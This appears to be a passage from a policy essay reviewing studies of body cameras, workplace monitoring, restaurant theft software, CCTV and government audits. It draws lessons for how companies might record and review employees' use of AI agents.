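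The researchers had told some units to record their entire shifts, expecting this to be harder for officers to evade than a rule about individual encounters. Officers disliked the rule and ignored it, and the researchers dropped it in July. An order to record continuously is different from a camera that does so by itself.

Officers also had little reason to fear the footage. The police eventually assigned a coordinator and six officers to manage it full-time, but this team watched almost none of it. In surveys, 80% of officers knew that they could be punished for not using the cameras, but only 9% had received a warning. Officers who said they had wounded someone with a firearm recorded less than their colleagues did, so discretion left supervisors with less footage of the officers they would most want to watch.

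The cameras still appeared to change what officers did. Stop-and-search and other encounters that officers initiated fell by 39% on camera shifts (95% confidence interval about 4% to 61%, calculated from the standard error). Residents had described officers slapping people and pulling their hair during such encounters, so this drop may have been an improvement. But responses to calls from the operations centre also fell, by 43%, and responses to requests for help in the street fell by 60%. This reduction in activity, often called de-policing, is a chilling effect on the people with power, who cut back on useful work as well as abuse.

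Magaloni and colleagues think that officers avoided encounters so they wouldn't have to record them, and that officers felt the high command had singled them out for scrutiny. They point out that the reduction largely disappeared on shifts when officers switched their cameras on. This is weak support because officers have a reason to start recording when they deal with an incident, so shifts with footage would contain more incidents even if the cameras hadn't discouraged anyone.

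Some of the apparent drop in activity may also be a drop in reporting. The figures count incidents that officers registered, and the rules required footage of those incidents. An officer who didn't want to film a stop could avoid making it or leave it unreported. A company would have the same problem if it judged its agent records by the number of tasks employees logged.

When the researchers gave supervisors cameras too, the chance that a shift registered an incident rose from about 1% to 4%. Supervisors may have pushed their officers to do more once they themselves were on camera. But the unit had only two supervisors, and the researchers assigned their cameras by the week, so a few unusual weeks could have produced much of the increase.

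The trial provides little evidence about serious violence. Officers fired their guns in only 27 incidents during the year, too few for Magaloni and colleagues to estimate an effect.

Other trials do not show that cameras make officers less active in general. Ariel and colleagues report that officers with cameras in Mesa, Arizona, searched and arrested fewer people but issued more citations and initiated more encounters. New York's officers logged more stops when they wore cameras. Whether officers do less seems to depend on what they think the footage will be used for, and nobody had made that clear to the officers in Rocinha.

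### Continuous recording in São Paulo

São Paulo's military police, a state force of about 80,000 officers who do ordinary patrol work, removed most of officers' control over when to record. The force began using body cameras in August 2020 and in June 2021 introduced a model that could record throughout a 12-hour shift.

*Improving democracy, accountability, transparency and legitimacy within police forces* (De Carvalho and Rossano, 2023) describes how the system worked in 2022 and 2023. The camera recorded silent, low-resolution video from the time an officer took it out of its dock until they put it back. Pressing a button added sound and improved the picture, starting from 90 seconds before the press. Officers therefore had some discretion over sound, but the camera filmed even if they did not press the button.

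The system logged every button press and the battery level, so an officer could not easily blame the equipment for missing sound. It also computed a hash for each video, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. Each sergeant had to review 30 videos a month, chosen at random from those that officers had started recording themselves, and give feedback. By one count in July 2022, sergeants had reviewed 1.26% of all officer-activated videos.

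According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do Body-worn Cameras Change Police Behavior in Brazil?*, the cameras led to 57% fewer killings by police where officers wore them and prevented 104 deaths in their first 14 months in the metropolitan region. NEV-USP (2024), a violence research centre at the University of São Paulo, attributes these estimates to a 2022 study by Joana Monteiro and colleagues, who compared areas with and without cameras.

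A later analysis by much the same team, *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), found a slightly smaller reduction. Cameras reached different precincts in June 2021, February 2022 and April 2022. For each group of precincts, the team compared the change in deaths after cameras arrived with the change over the same period in precincts still waiting for them. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a new statewide policy.

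Cameras prevented an estimated 0.2 deaths per precinct every two months, a 51.8% reduction from the starting level of 0.386. Counting deaths by month instead gave a reduction of about 36%, with a wider margin of error.

The police gave cameras first to precincts with more killings rather than choosing at random, and deaths there might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad period. However, killings in those precincts had been rising slightly relative to the others before the cameras arrived. If that trend had continued, the estimate would be too low. The evidence is weaker than a good randomised trial of the same size would provide, but the effect is large enough that only a large bias could explain it.

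A killing leaves a body, which gives investigators a reason to watch the video, so the chance that someone reviews footage of a death is far higher than 1.26%. This helps explain how cameras could halve killings even though sergeants reviewed so little footage. Most misuse of an AI agent would give no one a reason to check the records unless a victim complained, so São Paulo's results probably apply more to records of conspicuous harm than to records of quiet database searches.

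Continuous recording did not stop officers from trying to evade it. In September 2021, officers in São José dos Campos killed a robbery suspect. The force's internal investigators said he was unarmed and accused officers of placing a gun on his body while others blocked their cameras with their arms or turned away. Because all the officers had cameras, they could not hide everything. Even with this evidence, the public prosecutor declined to pursue the investigators' request to detain nine of the officers.

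### Whether São Paulo's police did less

Part of the fall in killings may have come from officers avoiding dangerous encounters. *Câmeras nos Uniformes Reduzem Mortes Decorrentes de Intervenção Policial?* (Tavares, Cabral and Ferrari Marcolino, 2024) compared 15 battalions that received cameras in June 2021 with 15 that did not, for six months before and after. It estimated a 73% reduction in deaths. It also found that cameras reduced the number of guns police seized, its proxy for risky encounters, by nearly half.

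The calculation starts from the estimate that cameras reduced seizures by 2.94 guns per battalion per month. Each additional gun seized was associated with 0.068 more deaths, so the drop in seizures implies 0.20 deaths avoided through fewer risky encounters, or 29% of the total reduction of 0.69.

The 29% is a rough figure. When police kill an armed person, they take the gun, so a fall in killings would reduce seizures even if officers confronted just as many armed people. But battalions seized about three fewer guns a month and killed only 0.69 fewer people. Even if police had taken one gun for every death, fewer deaths would account for less than a quarter of the drop in seizures.

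Seizures fell by 85% in special-action battalions, which handle more complex operations. In ordinary territorial battalions, seizures did not fall significantly, but killings fell by a similar proportion. Officers can evidently kill fewer people without giving up seizures.

This also partly reconciles the result with Fagundes and colleagues, who found no reduction in activity. They studied local precincts and counted many kinds of police work. Recorded dispatches rose by 12.6%, arrests stayed about the same and reports of domestic violence roughly doubled. Some of the increase may reflect better paperwork, as in Santa Catarina. But if many officers had been avoiding work, arrests would probably have fallen. Most plausibly, special units reduced their activity while ordinary patrols mostly did not.

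### São Paulo's reversal

According to Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *As câmeras corporais na Polícia Militar do Estado de São Paulo* (2025), killings by on-duty military police in São Paulo fell by 60.7% between 2020 and 2022, then rose by 153.5% by 2024, returning to about their 2020 level. Brasil de Fato notes that the second period covers the first half of Governor Tarcísio de Freitas's term.

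The state's support for the camera programme weakened over the same period. Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* concludes that cameras need supervision, sanctions and a favourable political environment. The force has changed its camera policy since de Carvalho and Rossano described it, so the 2022–23 rules on silent recording and monthly review are not a reliable guide to when cameras record now.

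The timing fits the idea that weaker recording and supervision led to more killings, but the size of the rise suggests that other things changed too. If cameras had reduced killings by 51.8% and then stopped working entirely, killings would have slightly more than doubled in the areas that had them. Statewide, killings rose to two and a half times their 2022 level, even though in March 2023 the force had only about half the cameras it needed to equip everyone. The 73% estimate would allow a larger rebound, but could explain the statewide rise only if most of the killings in 2022 had happened in camera battalions.

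A new governor can also change police tactics and what officers expect their commanders to tolerate. The number of military police murdered on duty rose 133% over the two years, to 14, which may mean that officers were entering more armed confrontations. Comparing battalions where recording or review weakened with battalions where it stayed the same would give better evidence, as Fagundes and colleagues did for the cameras' introduction.

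### When software reviews the footage

Even a camera that never stops recording has a limited effect if officers know that supervisors won't watch the video. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, a study of two Arizona police departments, describes a "footage review problem" in which agencies review only a fraction of what their officers record, though the theory behind cameras assumes that officers expect review. Software from the company Truleo is meant to address this by analysing the language in recordings, flagging incidents for supervisors and scoring each officer's professionalism over time. It draws attention to good conduct as well as bad.

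Michael White, Aili Malm and colleagues randomly assigned officers in Apache Junction and Casa Grande either to have their footage analysed in this way for six months or not. Officers in both groups wore cameras, so the trial tested the effect of adding review to existing recording. This is close to the comparison needed for agent records, although any effect could come from the software's feedback as well as from deterrence.

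Officers whose footage the software reviewed received more "high professionalism" ratings in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that pooled the departments, but those results weakened after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The two departments together had fewer than 100 officers, according to Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect.

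*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports clearer results from pre-registered randomised trials at two larger agencies. One agency was under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement that subjects a department to outside oversight. There, review by the software significantly reduced substandard conduct. At the other agency, which had no such oversight, the review increased highly professional conduct.

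WBHM's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* appears to describe these trials, and names the agencies as the Aurora police in Colorado and the Richland County sheriff's office in South Carolina. In Aurora, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The city still let its one-year, $250,000 contract with Truleo expire.

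The difference between the agencies could reflect different incentives. Officers under outside oversight may worry most about being caught behaving badly, which is deterrence, while officers elsewhere may see the software as a chance to earn credit, which is not. But a significant change on one measure in Aurora and on another in Richland County does not show that the effects differed, because each agency may also have had a smaller change on the other measure that the trial failed to detect.

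A more serious weakness is that Truleo's software both reviewed the footage and produced the professionalism scores. Officers who receive the scores can learn what raises them. If explaining the reason for a stop raises the score and swearing lowers it, an officer could improve his score by giving a polite explanation before every unjustified search, while the searches continued. Scoring the comparison group with the same software does not solve this, because those officers have had less opportunity to learn what raises the scores. Truleo also has a commercial interest in a measure that shows improvement.

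Human observers who did not know which officers were under review could check whether the scores reflect better conduct. *Artificial intelligence in police research* reports that all five measures from an AI program correlated to some extent with human observers' earlier coding of footage from a trial of de-escalation training. That is somewhat reassuring about the general approach, but those officers had not spent months receiving scores from the program, so they had no reason to perform for it. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of the claimed benefits before police forces adopt such systems.

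The Arizona trial also measured force and complaints, which do not depend on the software's judgement. They are better measures of whether review protects the public, but they are rare, so a trial would need many more officers to detect a change. A company testing automated review of AI agents would face the same choice. It could count the instructions that the automated reviewer flagged, which would be easy but would partly measure how well employees had learned to phrase their requests. Or it could have investigators examine a random sample from employees under review and employees not under review, without knowing which were which. This would cost more but give a more meaningful result.

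### Making the camera more visible

If cameras work by reminding people that someone is recording, a more visible camera should work better. *Behind the Yellow Sticker* (Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Miami Beach. For six months, all the officers in the trial wore cameras, but units randomly assigned to the test group also put bright yellow stickers reading "VIDEO & AUDIO" on theirs. Neither group had to announce that it was recording.

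Officers used force in 0.22% of encounters with a sticker and 0.14% without one, across about 28,400 encounters, according to Police1's *Body-worn cameras and the ‘civilizing effect’*. Those rates imply a 57% increase, although Police1 also reports 147% from the statistical analysis. The increase was greater in encounters that officers initiated.

Assaraf and colleagues describe the difference as statistically significant, but it rests on few incidents. If the encounters were split evenly, the rates correspond to about 31 uses of force with stickers and 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, even before adjusting for randomisation by unit rather than by encounter. The result depends heavily on the statistical model. It is decent evidence that the stickers had no large benefit, but weaker evidence that they caused harm.

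Nobody knows why the stickers might have increased force. People may have resented being filmed without an explanation, or officers may have felt that a conspicuous camera would justify their actions. A follow-up, *Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters* (Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues, 2026), examined all 48 recorded encounters in which officers had used force. Officers with stickers had more opportunities to treat people fairly, for example by listening or explaining a decision, but didn't take them. The researchers watched only encounters that had ended in force, so they could not tell whether officers handled peaceful encounters differently.

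The stickers were aimed mainly at the person in front of the officer. Officers in both groups already knew they were wearing cameras, so the trial cannot show whether a private reminder, such as a notice to someone instructing an AI agent, would restrain its recipient.

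## Studies of monitoring at work

Research on workplace monitoring covers both how well people work and whether they break rules, and it is easy to confuse results about the two. The telephone company employee who has an agent look up his former partner's address could handle more calls than anyone else on his floor and still misuse the customer database every week. Monitoring could therefore deter misuse even if it does not improve performance.

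Researchers use the term "counterproductive work behaviour" for any voluntary conduct that goes against an organisation's norms, including theft, long breaks, rudeness to colleagues and browsing the web on company time. Most such conduct is milder than using an agent to find someone's address.

### What the pooled studies measured

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of electronic monitoring and found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. It also found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. The later journal version, which covered 94 samples and 23,461 workers, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance and found that it increases stress.

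Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples and reached similar conclusions about performance and stress. They also estimated how monitoring relates to rule-breaking. Their results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) |
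|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Monitored workers broke slightly more rules than unmonitored workers. The correlation was 0.09, which means that if half of a group of 200 workers were monitored, about 55 of the 100 who broke the most rules would be monitored workers.

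The true correlation also varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation that Siegel and colleagues estimated at 0.16. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitored workers would break fewer rules than unmonitored workers in a little over a quarter of settings.

A correlation can't show that monitoring caused the rule-breaking. Only one of the studies of rule-breaking took place in a laboratory, and field studies in this literature mostly compare people who already work under monitoring with people who don't. Employers may install monitoring where they have a problem. Suppose that 20% of the workers in a warehouse steal, compared with 10% in a nearby office. The warehouse installs monitoring, and the share of its workers who steal falls to 15%. A survey would then find more theft among monitored workers, although monitoring had reduced the share who steal by a quarter.

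All the figures for rule-breaking came from workers or their colleagues. People who resent monitoring may be more willing to admit breaking rules. Employers' counts, on the other hand, miss most of what happens. *Do Internal Controls Mitigate Employee Theft in Chain Organizations?* (Chen and Sandino, 2008) cites an older survey in which 35% of retail employees admitted stealing from their company, while employers caught only about 5% of the workforce.

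The evidence on stress is better, and it is relevant to using feedback to improve conduct. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not.

### Theft in 392 restaurants

Servers in American chain restaurants can steal through the till in several ways. In the most common one, known as the wagon wheel, a customer pays for a drink, and the server then uses the computer to move that drink to the bill of another table that has ordered the same one. The server reprints the first bill without the drink and keeps the difference. Servers can also cancel an item, or mark it as free, after the customer has paid.

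The restaurants' till systems already logged these steps under each server's name. Restaurant Guard, an add-on from the till supplier NCR, searched the log for suspicious patterns and sent managers a weekly report on individual servers. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied the effects of its adoption at 392 restaurants in five chains. Like the Truleo trials of police footage, their study tested the effect of reviewing records that were already being kept.

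NCR also ran its software on older sales data, so the researchers could measure theft the same way before and after adoption. Managers never saw the thefts it found in the older data.

The restaurants adopted the software at different times, depending, according to NCR, on when its installation team could get there and not on which restaurants had the most theft. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare them using difference-in-differences, the method researchers used to study São Paulo's cameras.

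The researchers found little relation between how much theft a restaurant had earlier and when it adopted the software. Theft did appear to jump two weeks before adoption, which could have made a return to normal look like an effect of the software. But most of the jump came from one restaurant that lost more than $8,700 in two weeks. The researchers also repeated the analysis with randomly reassigned adoption dates, and the few significant effects were much smaller than those found with the actual dates.

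Detected theft averaged $108 a week per restaurant and fell by about $23, or 22%, after restaurants adopted the software. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although some restaurants dropped out of the data before the third month. The true effect may be larger than 22%, because the method partly compares late adopters with restaurants that already had the software, where theft was probably still falling.

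NCR designed the software to flag only thefts that a server could not explain away, so $108 is a small part of the total. A company could make its automated reviewer of agent records just as cautious. The reviewer would miss most misuse but seldom accuse an innocent person, and the restaurant results suggest it might still change behaviour.

Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, roughly 125 times the fall in detected theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, which rose by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8% of the bill. Servers may also have stopped hiding sales in ways the software couldn't detect. The journal version of *Cleaning House* also considers whether servers felt more fairly treated or sensed closer supervision in general.

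The revenue result is less certain than the theft result because the restaurants also adopted a weekly ranking of servers by productivity at the same time. Managers said they rarely used the rankings, and revenue also rose among bartenders, who were not ranked. Still, a productivity ranking could plausibly raise sales, while it seems less likely to reduce theft.

Replacing servers who stole does not appear to explain much of the fall in theft. Pierce and colleagues compared each restaurant with its own past, whoever worked there, and then compared each server with his or her own past, so that only people who had worked both before and after adoption could affect the result. Theft fell by five or six cents per hour worked in both comparisons. If replacing thieves had caused much of the fall, the fall within individual servers would have been clearly smaller.

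Few managers seem to have fired anyone. Training new servers is expensive, and the reports implicated so many people that managers would have had to replace a large part of their staff. Most seem to have told the servers about the software instead, through an announcement or a tactful conversation. Servers with previously detected thefts did become more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report flagged them, so they probably quit. Some may have moved to restaurants where stealing was easier, in which case the monitoring displaced their theft. Servers with no detected theft gained about two hours of work a week, while the others gained none.

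So servers changed their behaviour even though those the software caught usually kept their jobs. Perhaps they expected a harsher response than they got, or minded the manager knowing. If they expected a harsher response, the effect should have weakened as they learned how lenient managers were, but three months may be too short to show that. The study also couldn't measure every kind of theft, and a server who gave up the wagon wheel might have started taking steaks from the freezer instead.

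Chen and Sandino studied American convenience stores in 2003 and 2004 and found no direct relation between the share of a chain's expenses spent on security and the cash missing from its stores. Chains with more theft may spend more on security, which would hide any benefit. Stores with more staff on duty did lose less cash. An increase of one standard deviation in labour hours went with 25.7% less theft, which Chen and Sandino attribute to colleagues watching one another. Labour hours are a crude measure of that, since busier stores also differ in other ways. But if they are right, agents may remove a restraint, because an employee who once had to ask a colleague for a file can now get it through an agent without anyone noticing.

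### Call centres and hand-washing

In an experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues varied how much checking call-centre workers could perceive. The workers asked the public for donations and could report donations that nobody had made. Pierce and colleagues describe the result as a fall in fabricated reports among some workers when the risk of an audit rose, and regard the experimental design as the study's main advantage over their own. A company that announces more review of its agent records should likewise expect only some of its staff to respond.

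Bradley Staats and colleagues studied hand-washing in hospitals over a much longer period, tracking more than 5,200 nurses and other caregivers in 42 hospitals, some for up to three and a half years. Each wore a badge that recorded when they used a hand-sanitiser dispenser. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times a day per bed when tracking began.

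Caregivers without badges didn't change their habits. In the Boston police trial, by contrast, complaints also fell against officers who only worked near cameras. The hospitals could count dispenser uses without badges, so the badges added the identity of the user. If agent records work similarly, a company loses much of the benefit when several employees share one login.

Hand-washing improved until the 20th month and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of tracking. The researchers calculated that it would take ten years to fall to its level before the badges, but that is a long extrapolation from a study of this length. Human observers seem to have a much briefer effect. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, used electronic monitoring to study how caregivers behaved around human auditors, and found that the auditors'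 effect on hand-washing lasted only a limited time.

Nine hospital units stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Hand-washing there fell below its level before tracking began. Staats and colleagues suggest that three years of tracking had crowded out the caregivers' own motivation, so little remained when it ended. Their data don't measure motivation, and other explanations are possible. The nine units were not chosen at random, so a unit whose managers had lost interest in hand hygiene might have stopped tracking for that reason, and its staff might have washed their hands less anyway. Ending the tracking could also have signaled to staff that hand-washing no longer mattered. Whatever the cause, a company that starts reviewing agent records and later stops could end up with more misuse than it had at first.

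Skipping hand-washing is only loosely comparable to misuse. A nurse who skips it is usually busy or forgetful and gains a few seconds, unlike a colleague who opens a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity. A badge can help forgetful staff simply by reminding them.

### Why monitored people might break more rules

The deterrence model in its simplest form leaves out conscience. Suppose that doing wrong carries a moral cost, M, which is the amount a person would have to gain before breaking their own standards, even with no chance of being caught. The person then misuses the agent if

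G > p × S + M.

A record raises p. If it also lowers M, because people who know that someone is watching leave the policing to the watcher, it could either deter misuse or encourage it. Suppose that the telephone company employee's moral cost, M, is £2,000 and that monitoring reduces it by 10%. With 1% of records under review, his expected penalty is £113, but M has fallen by £200, so he is more likely to misuse the agent than if the company had kept no record. Reviewing just under 2% of records would offset the fall in M. If monitoring halved M, the company would have to review about 9%.

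Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, report evidence that monitoring does weaken people's moral reluctance to break rules. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This survey has the same weakness as the correlational studies, since employers may monitor the workplaces that already had the most trouble.

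Their experiment avoids that weakness. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them they would be working under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat, and more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. This is the opposite of what we would expect if recording made people more self-aware and therefore more careful.

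Fair treatment reduced the effect. Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. An employer can use this finding by keeping promises and explaining what the records are for, whether or not monitoring deters anyone.

Thiel and colleagues' *Harvard Business Review* article, written for managers, doesn't give the size of the increase in cheating. With 100 people in each group, only a large difference would be statistically significant. If 20% of the unmonitored group cheated, for example, about 32% or 33% of the monitored group would have to cheat for the difference to be significant. So either the effect is large or chance exaggerated it, as often happens in experiments of this size. The participants were doing a few tasks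 for researchers and probably had much less to lose than someone who risks dismissal. In the model's terms, S was small, which is when a fall in M should matter most.

Siegel and colleagues pooled 11 samples on rule-breaking, including work that Thiel's team published in 2021. That work is probably the same research as the experiment, so the pooled estimate shouldn't count as independent support for the experiment's findings.

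### Narrow and broad monitoring

Monitoring seems to work best when it targets a clearly defined act and people know that someone will learn who did it. The restaurant software checked for six kinds of suspicious transaction, and the call-centre audits for invented donations. Much of the research in the meta-analyses concerns broader monitoring of how people work. Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of hand-washing because it is a single, well-defined behaviour, so their average omits some of the best evidence for narrow monitoring.

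Thiel and colleagues make much the same distinction. They accept that monitoring can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers, and contrast their own results with targeted monitoring that leads to an immediate response, as when shop workers know they will lose their jobs if a camera catches them stealing. The model can explain this difference. A narrow check raises the chance of recognising one particular act, and it may do less damage to conscience because it doesn't treat everything a person does as suspect. In *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Pierce argues that the software made monitoring less intrusive because managers had less need to watch their staff constantly.

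This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies randomly assigned workers to narrow or broad monitoring. Part of the disagreement could also come from differences in how the studies measured rule-breaking. The restaurant researchers counted suspicious transactions, while the meta-analysis relied on workers' reports about themselves and each other.

Stating a purpose may matter less than how narrow the check is. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring without a purpose doesn't improve performance, but this doesn't establish whether monitoring with a purpose does. Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference in satisfaction, stress or performance between monitoring that had no stated purpose and monitoring that employers presented as a way to maintain performance. They had too few studies to compare rule-breaking. The restaurant study also doesn't show that employees need to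 know exactly what will happen to them, since managers' responses there varied and were mostly mild.

Both sets of results could hold in the same workplace. A server who resents the software might give up the wagon wheel because it is now risky, but start taking longer breaks. The higher sales and tips are evidence against such a shift in the restaurants, but a study that measures only the monitored act would normally miss it.

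For agent records, the evidence favours telling employees which acts the company checks for, such as address lookups without an open support ticket, over warning them that it may read everything. Narrow checks would also intrude less on workers' privacy. A company with many offices could test this by randomly giving some offices the specific notice and others the general one, then checking for both improper lookups and other misuse.

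## Public cameras, government audits and computer warnings

Most of the police officers and employees in the earlier studies worked for the organization that kept the record. The operator of a public camera films strangers, whom it can't fire and often can't identify. An AI company is in a similar position with customers who sign up under false names.

### Forty years of public cameras

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of research on closed-circuit television and pooled 76 evaluations. Each evaluation compared crime before and after installation in an area with cameras and in a similar area without them. Crime fell by 13% in the camera areas relative to the others, according to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*.

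Each result in the review is a ratio, where 1 means no effect. If crime falls from 100 offences to 80 where there are cameras and stays at 100 elsewhere, the ratio is 1.25. The table converts some of these ratios into percentage changes. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) lists the original ratios with their intervals.

| Type of crime, place or camera | Change in crime (95% interval) |
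|---|---|
| Vehicle crime | −14% (−25 to −2) |
| Property crime | −14% (−24 to −2) |
| Violent crime | −5% (−14 to +5) |
| All crime in car parks | −37% (−58 to −5) |
| All crime, with staff watching live | −15% (−21 to −7) |
| All crime, with recording only | −2% (−7 to +5) |

Crime also fell by 12% in residential areas. The cameras had no significant effect in town and city centres, where researchers carried out 33 of the evaluations.

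The car park figure comes from only eight evaluations, and cameras may explain only part of the drop, because many schemes also added lighting, fencing or guards. Across all settings, crime fell by 34% where cameras were combined with several other measures, but by only about 8% where they were used alone, and that smaller fall was not quite statistically significant. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017) reviewed seven studies with stronger designs, all randomised or natural experiments. According to the POP Center's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, those studies found reductions of 24–28% on public streets and in urban subway stations, but none in parking facilities. This is nearly the opposite of the larger review's pattern, so it is unclear where cameras work best.

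The College of Policing gives the larger review's evidence of impact its top rating, but Gaffney and colleagues rate the review "low" on a standard checklist and note that it did not assess the risk of bias in the individual studies. One possible source of bias is that cities often install cameras after an unusually bad year, when crime would probably have fallen anyway.

The most relevant comparison for agent records is between cameras that staff watched live and cameras that only recorded. Recording alone had little or no effect. This fits the deterrence model, since police can punish a stranger on a recording only if someone reports the crime, finds the footage and identifies the person.

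But no study randomly assigned cameras to live monitoring. The British evaluations found larger effects than the others, and none of them studied cameras that only recorded, so something else about British schemes may explain the effects attributed to live monitoring. Live monitoring also lets staff interrupt crimes, which can reduce crime even if recording deters no one. Staff can't always do this, because a study of 13 English schemes found that control rooms often had no direct line to the police and operators who saw a crime had to ring the emergency number.

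### Whether crime moved elsewhere

Fifty of the evaluations looked for displacement of crime into neighbouring areas. Six found it, while 15 found that crime fell in those areas too. Criminologists call this fall a diffusion of benefits, and it resembles the spillover in the body-camera trials. It may occur because offenders don't know exactly where the cameras' view ends.

These figures may understate displacement, because a thief who drives across the city or takes up another kind of theft would not appear in the comparison. *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2025) followed a camera scheme in Newark, New Jersey, for 11 years. Car theft fell significantly only in the third and fourth years, and the effect later faded. There were signs that robbery moved to nearby areas in the first two years (p = 0.09) and that theft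 from cars did so in years 9 to 11 (p = 0.06). The study tested several crimes and periods, so one or two results like these could easily arise by chance.

Misuse of AI agents might move elsewhere even if street crime seldom does, because switching to a model that keeps no log takes less effort than finding another suitable street.

### Certain audits in Indonesia

Audits of officials show the effect of more certain review more clearly than cameras do, because the officials have to keep accounts anyway and only the chance of review changes. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road, with an average budget of about $8,900. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely check theirs.

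To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors found out local prices and what workers had been paid. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always blows away or sinks in, so he also had four short test roads built to see how much went missing without theft.

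In villages without the announcement, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit (p = 0.058). When smaller works such as culverts were included, the difference was 9.1 percentage points (p = 0.034). Most versions of the analysis gave similar results, although in one the difference for roads alone was 4.8 points. Olken estimates a reduction of about eight points, or roughly 30% of the original level.

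The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Some villages had also received an audit during construction, but they did no better than villages still waiting for their first audit. Theft therefore seems to have fallen because of the threat of review rather than because of anything the auditors corrected.

Still, most of the missing money stayed missing even though the chance of an audit rose 25-fold. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually breaches of procedure. Half the villages had kept their expenditure ledger incorrectly, and 38% had not followed the rules on tendering. Villages with worse paperwork also had more money missing, so the auditors were looking in roughly the right places, but their evidence wasn't good enough for a prosecution. A missing receipt, for example, is suspicious but does not prove theft. In the deterrence model,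 review had become certain, but recognition remained weak. A company that reviews every agent record could have the same problem if the records show only that an employee skipped a step.

Prosecutions were rare, and officials had more to fear from their neighbours, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest only about 6% of spending would be missing in those villages when they were audited. So the certainty of an audit had more effect when the official had something at stake in the result.

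The audits may also have shifted some corruption into hiring. Auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. On average, 30% of all households got paid work on the road. Relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to get it in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Olken thinks favouritism is a more likely explanation than officials trusting their relatives to work hard, partly because people with many other social ties did not gain in the same way, but he does not consider the question settled.

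Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending themselves. His team sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. Total missing spending hardly changed, but missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. He suggests that workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had the same personal stake in materials such as gravel. If so, complaints could help curb misuse of AI agents that harms an identifiable person, such as looking up someone's address, but would do less against misuse that harms everyone a little.

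In some villages, the invitation came with an anonymous comment form. The forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out, a method that kept village officials from steering them to their supporters. Likewise, an employer should not route complaints about a manager's agent through that manager.

### Random audits in Brazil

Brazil uses a public lottery to choose which municipalities federal auditors will visit. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities on their first audit with others that had already had one. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited group, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed forms.

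The first audit did not raise the chance of another and, if anything, lowered it for a while, since the rules kept an audited municipality out of the next several lotteries. Avis and colleagues conclude that mayors had been unsure of the risk and raised their estimate of it after an audit of their own municipality. Mayors also seem to have learned from audits nearby. In places with a local AM radio station, corruption fell by 7.5% for each neighbouring municipality audited, but there was no such effect in places without local media.

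This supports the conjecture that publicising enforcement changes what people think they risk. A company that disciplines someone for misusing an agent but keeps it quiet loses much of the deterrent effect.

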